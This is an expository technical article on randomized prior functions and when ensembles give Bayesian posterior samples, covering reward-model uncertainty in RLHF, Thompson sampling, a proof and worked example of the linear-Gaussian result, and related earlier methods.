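# Randomized prior functions and when ensembles sample from a Bayesian posterior

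## Reward models, posterior sampling and three views of ensembles

A randomized prior function is a fixed, untrained random function that a designer adds to the output of a neural network in an ensemble, a group of networks that all learn the same task. Each network has its own random function, and training adjusts the network until the sum of the two fits the data. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed the technique so that ensemble members would keep making different predictions where they have no data. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, if the training labels also carry suitable random noise, each trained member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over possible models given the data. Researchers disagree about how much of this carries over to deep networks and to models of human preference,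 and about whether it needs to.

### Reward models and their uncertainty

A reward model scores a piece of behaviour, such as a language model's answer to a prompt, with higher scores for answers that people would like better. People are poor at assigning scores but much better at comparing answers, so developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer.

To turn those choices into numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present from a statistician's side. The probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

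$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training fits the reward function $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the predictions, and no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level. The reward model is often a pretrained language model whose final layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Developers then train a second language model to write answers that score highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

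Comparisons take human time, so it would help to ask about the pairs the reward model is unsure about. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this with short clips of Atari games and simulated robots. They trained several reward predictors, had each predict which clip of a pair a person would prefer, and asked people about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called the method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made the results worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that when Gleave and Irving (2022) used ensemble uncertainty to choose queries for language models, the queries did no better than random ones, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's errors.

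Uncertainty also matters after annotators have finished comparing answers. Optimisation pushes the language model towards answers unlike any they compared, where a high score may only reflect an error in the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on this effect, in which optimising hard enough against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger one. One defence is pessimism, which lowers the scores of answers on which the reward model is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this with the score $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\alpha$ an estimate of its uncertainty and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. But a standard reward model outputs only one number, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues,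 2026) points out that it offers no principled $\alpha$. Both exploration, which favours high $\alpha$, and pessimism, which penalises it, go wrong if $\alpha$ is close to zero where there are no data.

### Prior, posterior and label noise

Bayesian statistics defines the missing quantity, which a coin can illustrate. Let $\theta$ be the coin's unknown probability of heads. The prior is a distribution over $\theta$ before any flip; a uniform prior makes every value between 0 and 1 equally probable. The likelihood is the probability of the observed flips for a given $\theta$, which for a particular sequence of $h$ heads and $t$ tails is $\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. With the uniform prior, this is the Beta distribution with parameters $h+1$ and $t+1$. A posterior sample is one value of $\theta$ drawn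 at random from that distribution. In reward modeling, the unknown is the whole reward function, so a posterior sample is one complete reward model, drawn according to its probability given the prior and the data.

After one head and one tail, the posterior for $\theta$, a coin's probability of heads, has a standard deviation of about 0.22. After a hundred of each, it falls to about 0.035, but the next flip is no easier to predict. The posterior narrows because more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true function. The flips remain unpredictable because of noise in the labels. Osband and colleagues also use a coin to make this distinction, and argue that only epistemic uncertainty should guide exploration. Preference data contain both kinds. If annotators split evenly over two equally good answers, a thousand more judgments will make the 50% estimate more precise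 without making the next annotator's choice easier to predict. If the answers are in a language that doesn't appear in the data, a few judgments could teach the model a lot.

Calculating the posterior exactly is feasible for a coin or a linear regression with Gaussian noise, but not for a large neural network.

### Ensembles and the bootstrap

An ensemble is the usual substitute. A designer trains several models on the same task, varies some random ingredient between them, and reads the spread of their predictions as uncertainty. The models may differ only in their random initial weights. If five reward models all score an answer between 1.9 and 2.1, the designer takes the uncertainty to be low, whereas scores ranging from −1 to 5 would suggest that it is high.

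The bootstrap instead varies the data, training each member on a random resample or reweighting of the same set. From the labels 0, 1 and 1, one member might draw 1, 1, 1 and estimate an average of 1, while another might draw 0, 1, 0 and estimate 1/3. Christiano and colleagues bootstrapped their ensemble by sampling comparisons from their database with replacement. Each predictor received as many comparisons as the database held, with some repeated and others missing.

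Osband and Van Roy (2015), in *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, observe that the spread produced by the bootstrap resembles a posterior with an extremely weak prior. One variant, which gives the data points random weights instead of resampling them, has an exact Bayesian interpretation. But both versions can only use values already in the data. This limitation becomes serious when the learner's choices determine which data it collects.

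### Bandits, Thompson sampling and regret

The bandit problem is the simplest setting of that kind. In each round, a learner picks one of several actions, or arms, and sees only that action's reward. For example, a website shows a visitor one of three adverts and records whether the visitor clicks on it. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat training a language model as a bandit problem in which the prompt is the context and the answer is the action. Much of the theory concerns the linear bandit, where $d$ numerical features describe each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features with unknown weights.

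Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one model from the posterior in each round and takes the action that is best under that model. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, work through a case with three arms and uniform priors. The learner has tried arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400, and arm 3 only five times with 2. A greedy learner, which always takes the arm with the best estimate, would play arm 1 more or less forever. A learner that occasionally picks an arm at random would waste many of its experiments on arm 2, which is almost certainly worse than arm 1. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best one. It therefore keeps exploring arm 3, which could still turn out to be better than arm 1,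 and almost never tries arm 2.

Regret measures how well such a method does. It is the reward lost against always taking the best action,

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(\mu^{*} - \mu_{A_t}\big),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the expected reward of the best action and $\mu_{A_t}$ that of the action taken in round $t$. Playing an arm that succeeds 80% of the time for 100 rounds, when another succeeds 90% of the time, costs a regret of 10. Frequentist regret is for a fixed truth, whatever it happens to be. Bayesian regret is averaged over the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to two possible worlds, and a method loses 10 in one and 200 in the other. Its Bayesian regret is 105, but a frequentist guarantee that covers both worlds has to allow for 200. A good method has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round goes to zero.

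### The ensemble that has only seen zero

Osband and Van Roy give a small example in which the bootstrap fails this test. One arm always gives a reward of $\epsilon$, a small amount such as 0.01. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability $2\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is twice as high. The learner tries each arm once, then in every later round resamples its history and plays the arm with the higher resampled average.

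With probability $1-2\epsilon$, or 98% when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the single try of the better arm gives a reward of 0. Every resample of that arm's history then averages 0, while every resample of the other arm's history averages exactly $\epsilon$. The learner therefore never plays the better arm again and loses $\epsilon$ of expected reward in every later round. A larger ensemble would not help, because all its members would resample the same zero.

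Osband and Van Roy remedy this by adding artificial data. Before each draw, they add one artificial reward per arm, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, and resample the real and artificial rewards together. The better arm's average now sometimes comes out above $\epsilon$, and the learner tries it again. In their simulations, the choice among three kinds of bootstrap made little difference, but adding artificial data made a large one. The artificial rewards act as a prior because they supply uncertainty that the observations cannot.

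Osband and colleagues describe the same failure in deep networks. If an environment has so far given no reward, every resample consists of zeros, and a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations missing from its data. Its members then agree where they have no evidence, and their agreement looks just like confidence. Networks that start from different random weights can still disagree away from the data, but the bootstrap does not ensure that they do. An ensemble of reward models can fail in the same way. If every comparison so far concerns answers in English, no resample contains a French one, and any disagreement over French answers comes from how the members generalise from English.

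A randomized prior function addresses this directly. Member $k$ predicts $f_k(x) + p_k(x)$, where $p_k$ is a fixed random function and $f_k$ is trained. Where the observed reward is zero, training pushes $f_k$ towards $-p_k$, and so the sum towards zero. Elsewhere, the data doesn't force the two to cancel. Some members will therefore predict a positive reward in places the learner has not visited, and when the learner acts on one of those members, it goes there.

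### Three views

Osband, Van Roy and their colleagues consider such ensembles good approximate posteriors. Osband and colleagues present the exact result for linear models as a "sanity check" and rely on experiments to support the approach for deep networks. In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) replace the posterior in Thompson sampling with an ensemble and pick one member at random in each round.

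A stricter view holds that a trained ensemble must be corrected before it represents a posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) argues that an ordinary ensemble of very wide networks, trained on squared error, can't be interpreted as a set of posterior samples, and adds a random function of a particular form to make that interpretation valid. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) agrees that ordinary ensembles lack this interpretation and uses a different construction to obtain exact posterior samples at infinite width.

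*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) and *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) show that regret in a linear bandit stays under control if a constant fraction of the ensemble's members is optimistic, meaning that the best reward such a member predicts is higher than the best reward truly available. Their algorithms deliberately widen the ensemble's spread to make enough members optimistic. This condition is weaker than following the posterior, which the guarantees do not require.

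The views differ in the kinds of network and label they consider. The exact results of He and colleagues and of Zanger and colleagues hold in the limit of infinite width, where training does not change the features that a network computes from its input. Networks used in practice are finite and do learn features. The exact linear result assumes Gaussian noise on a numerical label, while a preference label records a choice between two answers and has the logistic likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model.

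Osband and colleagues used an ensemble of 20 networks in one of their main experiments, whereas the guarantees for linear bandits require the number of members to grow with the feature dimension $d$. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model of modest size.

Lu and Van Roy show that the members of a linear ensemble are independent posterior samples when the sequence of actions is set in advance, but in a bandit the members choose the actions. If random noise raises one member's estimate for an advert, the website will show that advert more often, and every member will then train on the resulting clicks.

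## The exact result for linear models with Gaussian noise

A linear model predicts a label by multiplying each feature of an input by an unknown weight and adding up the results, written $x^\top\theta$. Suppose that the observed labels also contain Gaussian noise, so that $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \epsilon_i$ with independent $\epsilon_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$, and that the prior on the weights is $N(\bar\theta,\lambda I)$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ hold the features of the $n$ observations, and let the vector $y$ hold their labels. The posterior is then Gaussian too, with

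$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[\theta\mid\mathcal D] = \Lambda^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb E[\theta\mid\mathcal D] = \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \frac{1}{\lambda}\bar\theta\Big).$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ measures precision, the inverse of variance. The data contribute $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ to it and the prior contributes $I/\lambda$. The labels $y$ appear in the mean but not in the covariance, so the posterior uncertainty depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

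### Lemma 3 and its two forms

Lemma 3 of Osband and colleagues shows how to replace this calculation with training. For each ensemble member, we first draw a perturbed label $\tilde y_i \sim N(y_i,\sigma^2)$ for every observation and a weight vector $\tilde\theta \sim N(\bar\theta,\lambda I)$ from the prior.

In the anchored form, the member then fits its weights to the perturbed labels and pays a penalty for leaving $\tilde\theta$:

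$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\theta\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|^2 .$$

In the additive form, $\tilde\theta$ defines a fixed function $x^\top\tilde\theta$, which is the randomized prior function. The member trains a second set of weights $\delta$ on whatever that function leaves unexplained, with a penalty for leaving zero, and predicts with the sum:

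$$\hat\theta = \tilde\theta + \arg\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\tilde\theta - x_i^\top\delta\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\delta\|^2 .$$

By the lemma, $\hat\theta$ is an exact sample from the posterior in both cases, provided the penalty weight is $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The weight increases with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and decreases with the prior variance $\lambda$.

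### The proof

Osband and colleagues give the proof in one line. In full, it begins with the anchored form, which is a ridge regression, meaning least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

$$-2X^\top(\tilde y - X\theta) + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}(\theta-\tilde\theta) = 0.$$

Dividing by $2\sigma^2$ and collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $\Lambda\theta = X^\top\tilde y/\sigma^2 + \tilde\theta/\lambda$. Because of the term $I/\lambda$, the matrix $\Lambda$ always has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution:

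$$\hat\theta = \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top\tilde y + \frac{1}{\lambda}\tilde\theta\Big).$$

With the data held fixed, the only random quantities on the right are $\tilde y$ and $\tilde\theta$. They are independent Gaussians, and $\hat\theta$ is a linear function of them, so $\hat\theta$ is also Gaussian. Its mean and covariance determine its distribution, so we only need to check those two.

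For the mean, replace $\tilde y$ by its average $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ by its average $\bar\theta$. The result is the posterior mean. For the covariance, the labels contribute noise with covariance $\sigma^2 I$ and the prior draw contributes $\lambda I$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\hat\theta] = \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^4}X^\top(\sigma^2 I)X + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}(\lambda I)\Big)\Lambda^{-1} = \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\Big)\Lambda^{-1} = \Lambda^{-1}.$$

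The bracket in the middle equals $\Lambda$ and cancels one of the two inverses. The label noise contributes the data's share of this precision, and the prior draw contributes the prior's share. Removing either source of noise makes the covariance too small.

Substituting $\theta = \tilde\theta + \delta$ turns the anchored loss into the additive one, with penalty $\|\delta\|^2$ and error $\tilde y_i - x_i^\top\tilde\theta - x_i^\top\delta$. This step relies on linearity, which makes adding the two weight vectors equivalent to adding the two functions. The equivalence fails in a network that multiplies two weights together, such as $f(x)=abx$. If the prior draw and the trained weights are both $(1,1)$, adding the functions gives $2x$, but adding the weights gives $(2,2)$ and hence $4x$. The anchored and additive forms are therefore different methods in deep networks.

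### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta_1$ for the quality of a system's answers in English and $\theta_2$ for its answers in French. The weights have independent $N(0,1)$ priors, and the noise variance is 1. Three annotators gave English answers, which each have features $(1,0)$, scores of 0, 2 and 4. Nobody has scored a French answer.

Here $X^\top X$ has a 3 in the diagonal entry for $\theta_1$ and zeros elsewhere, so the posterior precision is 4 for $\theta_1$ and 1 for $\theta_2$. The posterior for $\theta_1$ is $N(1.5,\,0.25)$, since the labels sum to 6 and $6/4=1.5$. The posterior for $\theta_2$ is still the prior, $N(0,1)$.

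An ensemble member trained by the anchored form ends up with

$$\hat\theta_1 = \frac{\tilde y_1+\tilde y_2+\tilde y_3+\tilde\theta_1}{4}, \qquad \hat\theta_2 = \tilde\theta_2 .$$

The prior draw acts as a fourth label. The average of four independent numbers with variance 1 has variance 1/4, and since their means are 0, 2, 4 and 0, it has mean 1.5. The procedure therefore reproduces the posterior for both weights.

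One member might draw the label noise 0.6, −0.2 and −0.8 and the prior weights 0.8 and −1.3. Its perturbed labels are 0.6, 1.8 and 3.2, so $\hat\theta_1 = (5.6+0.8)/4 = 1.6$ and $\hat\theta_2=-1.3$. In the additive form, the prior function predicts 0.8 for English answers, leaving residuals of −0.2, 1.0 and 2.4. The trained part fits these with a weight of $3.2/4 = 0.8$, so the two parts again sum to 1.6. The data don't affect the trained part for French, so the member's prediction for French answers is its prior draw, −1.3.

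Each ensemble member is an exact sample from the posterior, but a small ensemble can still miss parts of it. With five members, there is about a 42% chance that none has a value of $\theta_1$ more than one standard deviation above the posterior mean.

### Leaving out one ingredient at a time

The same example makes it easy to measure what each ingredient does.

| Procedure | English weight $\theta_1$: mean, variance | French weight $\theta_2$: mean, variance |
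|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, and the full procedure | 1.5, 0.25 | 0, 1 |
| No label noise | 1.5, 0.0625 | 0, 1 |
| No prior draws | 1.5, 0.1875 | 0, 0 |
| Additive form from zero, no penalty | 2, 0.333 | 0, 1 |
| Bootstrap instead of Gaussian noise | 1.5, 0.5625 | 0, 1 |
| Bootstrap, if all three labels had been 2 | 1.5, 0.0625 | 0, 1 |

Without label noise, only the prior draw varies between members. It enters $\hat\theta_1$ with weight 1/4, so the variance for English is 1/16. This is a quarter of the correct value, so the ensemble is overconfident about English answers, but its confidence about French ones is correct. Without prior draws, the variance for English is 3/16, which is closer to correct, but every member sets the French weight to exactly 0, the same failure as in the bootstrap learner that has seen only zeros.

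If both ingredients are missing, every member arrives at 1.5 and 0, so the ensemble has no spread. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, state this as a general result for linear regression. The penalty gives the loss a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting weights, so random initialisation adds no diversity.

Without label noise, enlarging the prior draws generally cannot correct the variance in every direction at once. In the example, multiplying the prior variance by 4 gives the correct variance of 0.25 for English, but raises the variance for French to 4, when it should be 1. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that remains after any such tuning, provided that the ensemble still has the correct mean. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two distributions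 coincide. The bound depends on how unevenly the data inform the model in different directions, and is 0.22 for this example. The best compromise multiplies the prior variance by 2.5, which gives variances of about 0.16 for English and 2.5 for French. The bound falls to zero if the data inform every direction equally. With three scores for French answers as well, a factor of 4 would be correct for both weights.

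The table's row without a penalty matters in practice because the algorithm that Osband and colleagues give for deep networks has no separate penalty term. Without the penalty, the trained part in the linear example cancels the prior function wherever there are data. Each member's English weight is then the average of its three perturbed labels, and the prior no longer shrinks it towards 0. The result is the posterior for a designer with no prior opinion about English answers. For French answers, the prior function is unchanged only because the trained part's French weight starts at zero and stays there during training. Networks normally start from random weights. If the trained part's French weight started from a random value with variance 0.5, it would keep that value, and the ensemble's variance for French would be 1.5.

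Too heavy a penalty also gives the wrong mean and variance. With penalty weight $c$, the English weight has mean $6/(3+c)$ and variance $(3+c^2)/(3+c)^2$. At $c=3$, these are 1 and 1/3. In this example the variance is smallest at the correct value, $c=1$, so a wrong penalty both moves the mean away from 1.5 and widens the spread.

The bootstrap replaces Gaussian noise of a known size with the variation observed in the labels. The labels 0, 2 and 4 have a variance of 8/3 around their average, so the sum of three labels drawn with replacement has a variance of 8, and the English weight has a variance of $(8+1)/16 = 0.5625$. If the labels had all been 2, every resample would have been identical, and only the prior draw would have varied the weight. The posterior variance is 0.25 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the labels. The discrepancy is worst with only a few labels, when uncertainty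 matters most, and shrinks as the number of labels grows and their observed variance settles near the true noise variance.

Osband and colleagues nevertheless use the bootstrap in their experiments because it lets the noise vary between states of the environment. They also show its weakness on a dataset of eleven points along a line, with the rightmost point labelled 5 and the others labelled 0. The bootstrapped networks disagree to the right of the data but hardly at all to the left.

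### The conditions

The proof uses five conditions: a linear model, Gaussian noise of known variance, a matched penalty, exact optimisation, and data whose selection did not depend on the members' random draws. The example showed what happens when the penalty is mismatched, and violating each of the other conditions has a different effect.

The model must be linear in the weights, meaning that the prediction is a weighted sum, but it can depend on the input in any way. In a model such as $f(x)=abx$, with weights $a$ and $b$, the loss is not quadratic in the weights. The solution is then not a linear function of the noise, so the proof that $\hat\theta$ is Gaussian fails at that step.

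The Gaussian noise and Gaussian prior matter for the same reason. A different noise distribution, such as the logistic likelihood used for preference labels, would replace the squared error with another function, and the minimum would no longer depend linearly on the perturbed labels. In reinforcement learning, algorithms often calculate labels partly from the network's own predictions. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) points out that such labels are not noisy observations of the true value.

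A designer who changes the penalty can still run the procedure but may not know which prior the result corresponds to. *Sparse Bayesian Inference with Regularized Gaussians* (2023), a set of slides from DTU Compute, a department of the Technical University of Denmark, explicitly describes this trade-off. The method perturbs the data with Gaussian noise and adds a penalty that sets many unknowns to exactly zero. Standard optimisation software can then do the sampling, but the prior is only implicit in the procedure.

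The noise variance has to be known because it enters both the perturbation and the penalty. If the designer of the example had assumed a variance of 4, the ensemble would have sampled $\theta_1$ from $N(0.86,\,0.57)$, which is the exact posterior for a model with the wrong noise variance. The labels 0, 2 and 4 don't rule out either value, so a careful Bayesian would treat the variance as unknown too. The posterior for the weights would then generally not be Gaussian. One remedy is to alternate between sampling the variances given the current weights and running the perturbed fit with those variances. DTU Compute (2024) describes this scheme for a model with unknown noise and prior scales. If the variance differs between inputs but is known, this alternation is unnecessary. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that the ensemble still matches the posterior if each label's perturbation has that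 label's noise variance and each squared error is divided by the same variance.

The result requires exact optimisation, which means that each member reaches the minimum of its loss. Suppose instead that each member of the example ensemble starts at its prior draw and stops halfway to its solution. The English weight then follows $N(0.75,\,0.44)$ across members, which lies between the prior and the posterior. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) obtains an exact sample from gradient descent in the ideal case where the steps shrink towards zero, and only an approximate one with a finite step size. Neural network training usually stops early and rarely finds a global minimum, so it does not meet the condition of exact optimisation even where a linear approximation of the network would be good.

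The last condition is that the data $X$ and $y$ stay fixed while the proof averages over the noise. If a member's noise influenced which inputs the learner observed, as happens when members choose actions in a bandit, then the data contain information about the noise, and the noise no longer has mean zero given the data. Adaptive data collection alone does not cause this problem. A learner that redraws every perturbation from scratch after each observation satisfies the condition again, but it must refit on the whole history each time.

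### Fixed features and Gaussian processes

The model only needs to be linear in its weights, so the result also holds for any fixed transformation of the input. If $\phi(x)$ lists the features $1$, $x$ and $x^2$, the model is a parabola in $x$ but still linear in its three weights, and the proof still works with $\phi(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$. The features could also come from a pretrained language model whose weights are frozen while a final layer is trained. If the targets are numerical scores with Gaussian noise, each final layer in an ensemble would be an exact posterior sample. The result does not cover networks whose features change during training.

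There can even be infinitely many features. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two points. A linear model with the prior above is an example, with $k(x,x')=\lambda\,\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$. To sample a function from its posterior, draw a whole function $\tilde f$ from the prior, perturb the labels as before, and correct the function where it misses them:

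$$f(x) = \tilde f(x) + k(x,X)\,(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\big(\tilde y - \tilde f(X)\big).$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values between every pair of observed inputs, $k(x,X)$ contains those between $x$ and each observed input, and $\tilde f(X)$ lists the drawn function's values at the observed inputs. The formula again has the additive form, with $\tilde f$ as the randomized prior function and the second term as the trained part. Through the kernel, the observed data also affect the trained part at similar inputs. If $x$ has zero covariance with every observed input, the trained part is zero and only the prior draw remains.

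Statisticians call this formula pathwise conditioning. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that, for a finite number of features, it is equivalent to sampling by perturbed training. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, and let $c=\sigma^2/\lambda$. The link is the identity

$$(\Phi^\top\Phi + cI)^{-1}\Phi^\top = \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top + cI)^{-1},$$

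which follows from multiplying $\Phi^\top\Phi\Phi^\top + c\,\Phi^\top$ out in two ways. The left side is the ridge solution, with one equation for each feature. The right side has one equation for each observation, and it needs only inner products between feature vectors, which the kernel supplies even when the vectors are infinitely long.

In the worked example, the kernel is 1 between two English answers and 0 between an English and a French answer. The formula gives the same member as before, with values of $0.8 + 3.2/4 = 1.6$ for English and −1.3 for French.

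Solving the equations directly still takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations, and drawing $\tilde f$ exactly at many points takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. A large but finite set of random features gives an approximate draw with less computation, but the samples are then only as good as that approximation.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap, from 1981, is an early procedure that produces exact posterior samples through random perturbations, in this case random weights on the observations. For three observations, two random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces, whose lengths are the weights. If the labels are 0, 2 and 4, their weighted average has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2/3. The prior over the distribution of labels puts no probability on values that have not occurred, so if all the labels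 are 2, the posterior is certain that the average is 2. Lemma 3 differs because its uncertainty comes from an assumed noise variance and an explicit prior over the model's weights.

Petroleum engineers developed the anchored form in the 1990s and called it randomized maximum likelihood. They use it to infer a map of the rock properties in an underground reservoir from measurements such as the pressure in wells. For each sample, they draw a map from the prior, add noise to the measurements, and look for a map that fits the noisy measurements and stays close to the drawn one. The samples come exactly from the posterior if the measurements depend linearly on the rock properties and the noise and prior are Gaussian. In a real reservoir the dependence is nonlinear, so the method is an approximation.

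Papandreou and Yuille's *Gaussian sampling by local perturbations* (2010) gives a more general version of the lemma, for models whose loss is a sum of squared terms, each with its own target and variance. Adding Gaussian noise of the matching variance to every target and then minimizing the loss produces a sample. Papandreou and Yuille restate the result in *Perturb-and-MAP Random Fields* and prove it by matching the mean and covariance, as above. Lemma 3 is the special case with $n$ terms for the observations, whose targets are the labels, and $d$ terms for the prior, whose targets are the prior means.

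They were interested in images, and in one example they fill in an image from its values along the edges, using a prior under which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. An equation solver finds the most probable image in a fraction of a second. Running the same solver on perturbed targets gives a random sample from the posterior just as quickly, without the long chain of small random steps that standard sampling methods need.

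Papandreou and Yuille also tried to extend the idea beyond Gaussians, to problems where each pixel takes one of a few labels, such as foreground or background. Perturbation can still give exact samples there, using noise from the Gumbel distribution, but every possible labelling of the whole image needs its own independent noise value. An image of only 100 pixels with two labels would need $2^{100}$ of them. In practice they perturb each pixel's terms separately, which produces samples close to the right distribution, though they acknowledge that it isn't clear how close. Preference labels are also discrete, so they may present the same difficulty.

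The name "sample-then-optimize" comes from a paper that Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) describes their result for linear models with noiseless labels and more weights than observations. Each ensemble member draws its starting weights from the prior and runs gradient descent, with no penalty and no label noise, until it fits the data, and its final weights are a sample from the posterior.

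This works because gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the predictions on the data. Take a single noiseless observation with features $(1,1)$ and label 2. A member that starts at $(0.8,-1.3)$ predicts −0.5, so the sum of its weights must rise by 2.5. Gradient descent adds 1.25 to each weight, and the member ends at $(2.05,-0.05)$. The sum is now 2, which fits the observation, and the difference between the weights is still 2.1, as in the prior draw. The starting point therefore serves as the anchor. This is consistent with the finding of Dwaracherla and colleagues that random initialisation produces no spread, which applies when the loss has a single minimum. Without a penalty, and with more weights than observations, the loss has infinitely many minima, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

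*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) later adapted the recipe to large data sets. It computes the posterior mean with one ordinary fit to the real labels, then adds a separate fit to pure noise for each sample. It also moves the noise from the labels into the anchor, which leaves the solution unchanged. In the notation above, each member is fit to the true labels with the anchor $\tilde\theta + (\lambda/\sigma^2)X^\top z$, where $z$ is the noise that would have been added to the labels. Gradients estimated from small random batches are then more accurate, at least when the prior constrains the weights more than the data do.

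In the worked example, this combined anchor has a variance of 4 for the English weight and 1 for the French weight. Of the 4, 1 comes from the prior and 3 from the label noise. Choosing these variances requires knowing $X$. Pearce and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), use a simpler method that draws the anchors from the prior alone and leaves the labels unchanged. They apply this to neural networks and call the result an anchored ensemble. Their analysis of a simplified case suggests that such an ensemble has the correct centre but tends to underestimate the variance. The second row of the table shows an example, where the English weight is centred on 1.5 but has a variance of 0.0625 instead of the posterior's 0.25.

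## The view that ensembles with random priors are good approximate posteriors

Osband, Van Roy and their colleagues judge an ensemble by its predictions and the decisions they lead to. By that standard, a deep ensemble can approximate a posterior well even though nobody has proved that its members are posterior samples. Their evidence comes from tasks that a learner can solve only by exploring, and from a score that measures how close an ensemble's predictions are to those of the exact posterior.

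### From artificial data to Bootstrapped DQN

The artificial rewards that Osband and Van Roy used to fix the bootstrap can also make it reproduce Thompson sampling exactly, if every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose an arm has succeeded twice and failed three times, and the prior on its success rate is uniform. If we add one artificial success and one artificial failure, then give each of the seven results an independent random weight from an exponential distribution, the successes' share of the total weight follows a Beta(3, 4) distribution, which is the posterior. Regret bounds for Thompson sampling therefore apply to this bootstrap. When rewards can take many values, a designer can't add one artificial result for each. Osband and Van Roy instead draw a chosen number of artificial results at random, and the ratio of artificial to real data determines the strength of the prior.

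They also wanted a method for reinforcement learning, where the benefit of an action may only appear many steps later. A Q-function gives the total future reward a learner can expect from taking a given action in a given state and acting well afterwards. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates this function with a neural network. A standard DQN explores by taking a random action now and then, which almost never produces the long run of correct actions that a distant reward may require. Osband and Van Roy proposed drawing one Q-function at the start of each episode and acting on it until the episode ends. The learner then sometimes takes steps that bring no reward or information themselves, because they lead to a place where it can learn something. They call this deep exploration.

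In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) turned the proposal into a practical algorithm. Their network has shared lower layers and ten output branches, or heads, each of which estimates its own Q-function. The learner picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. Keeping the same head mattered in a test with a large reward at the far end of a chain of states. Versions that picked a new head at every step, or followed the heads' majority vote, failed when the chain was long. On 49 Atari games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human performance about 30% faster on average than DQN, although their peak scores were roughly similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. However, Bootstrapped DQN did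 not properly learn from reaching the key.

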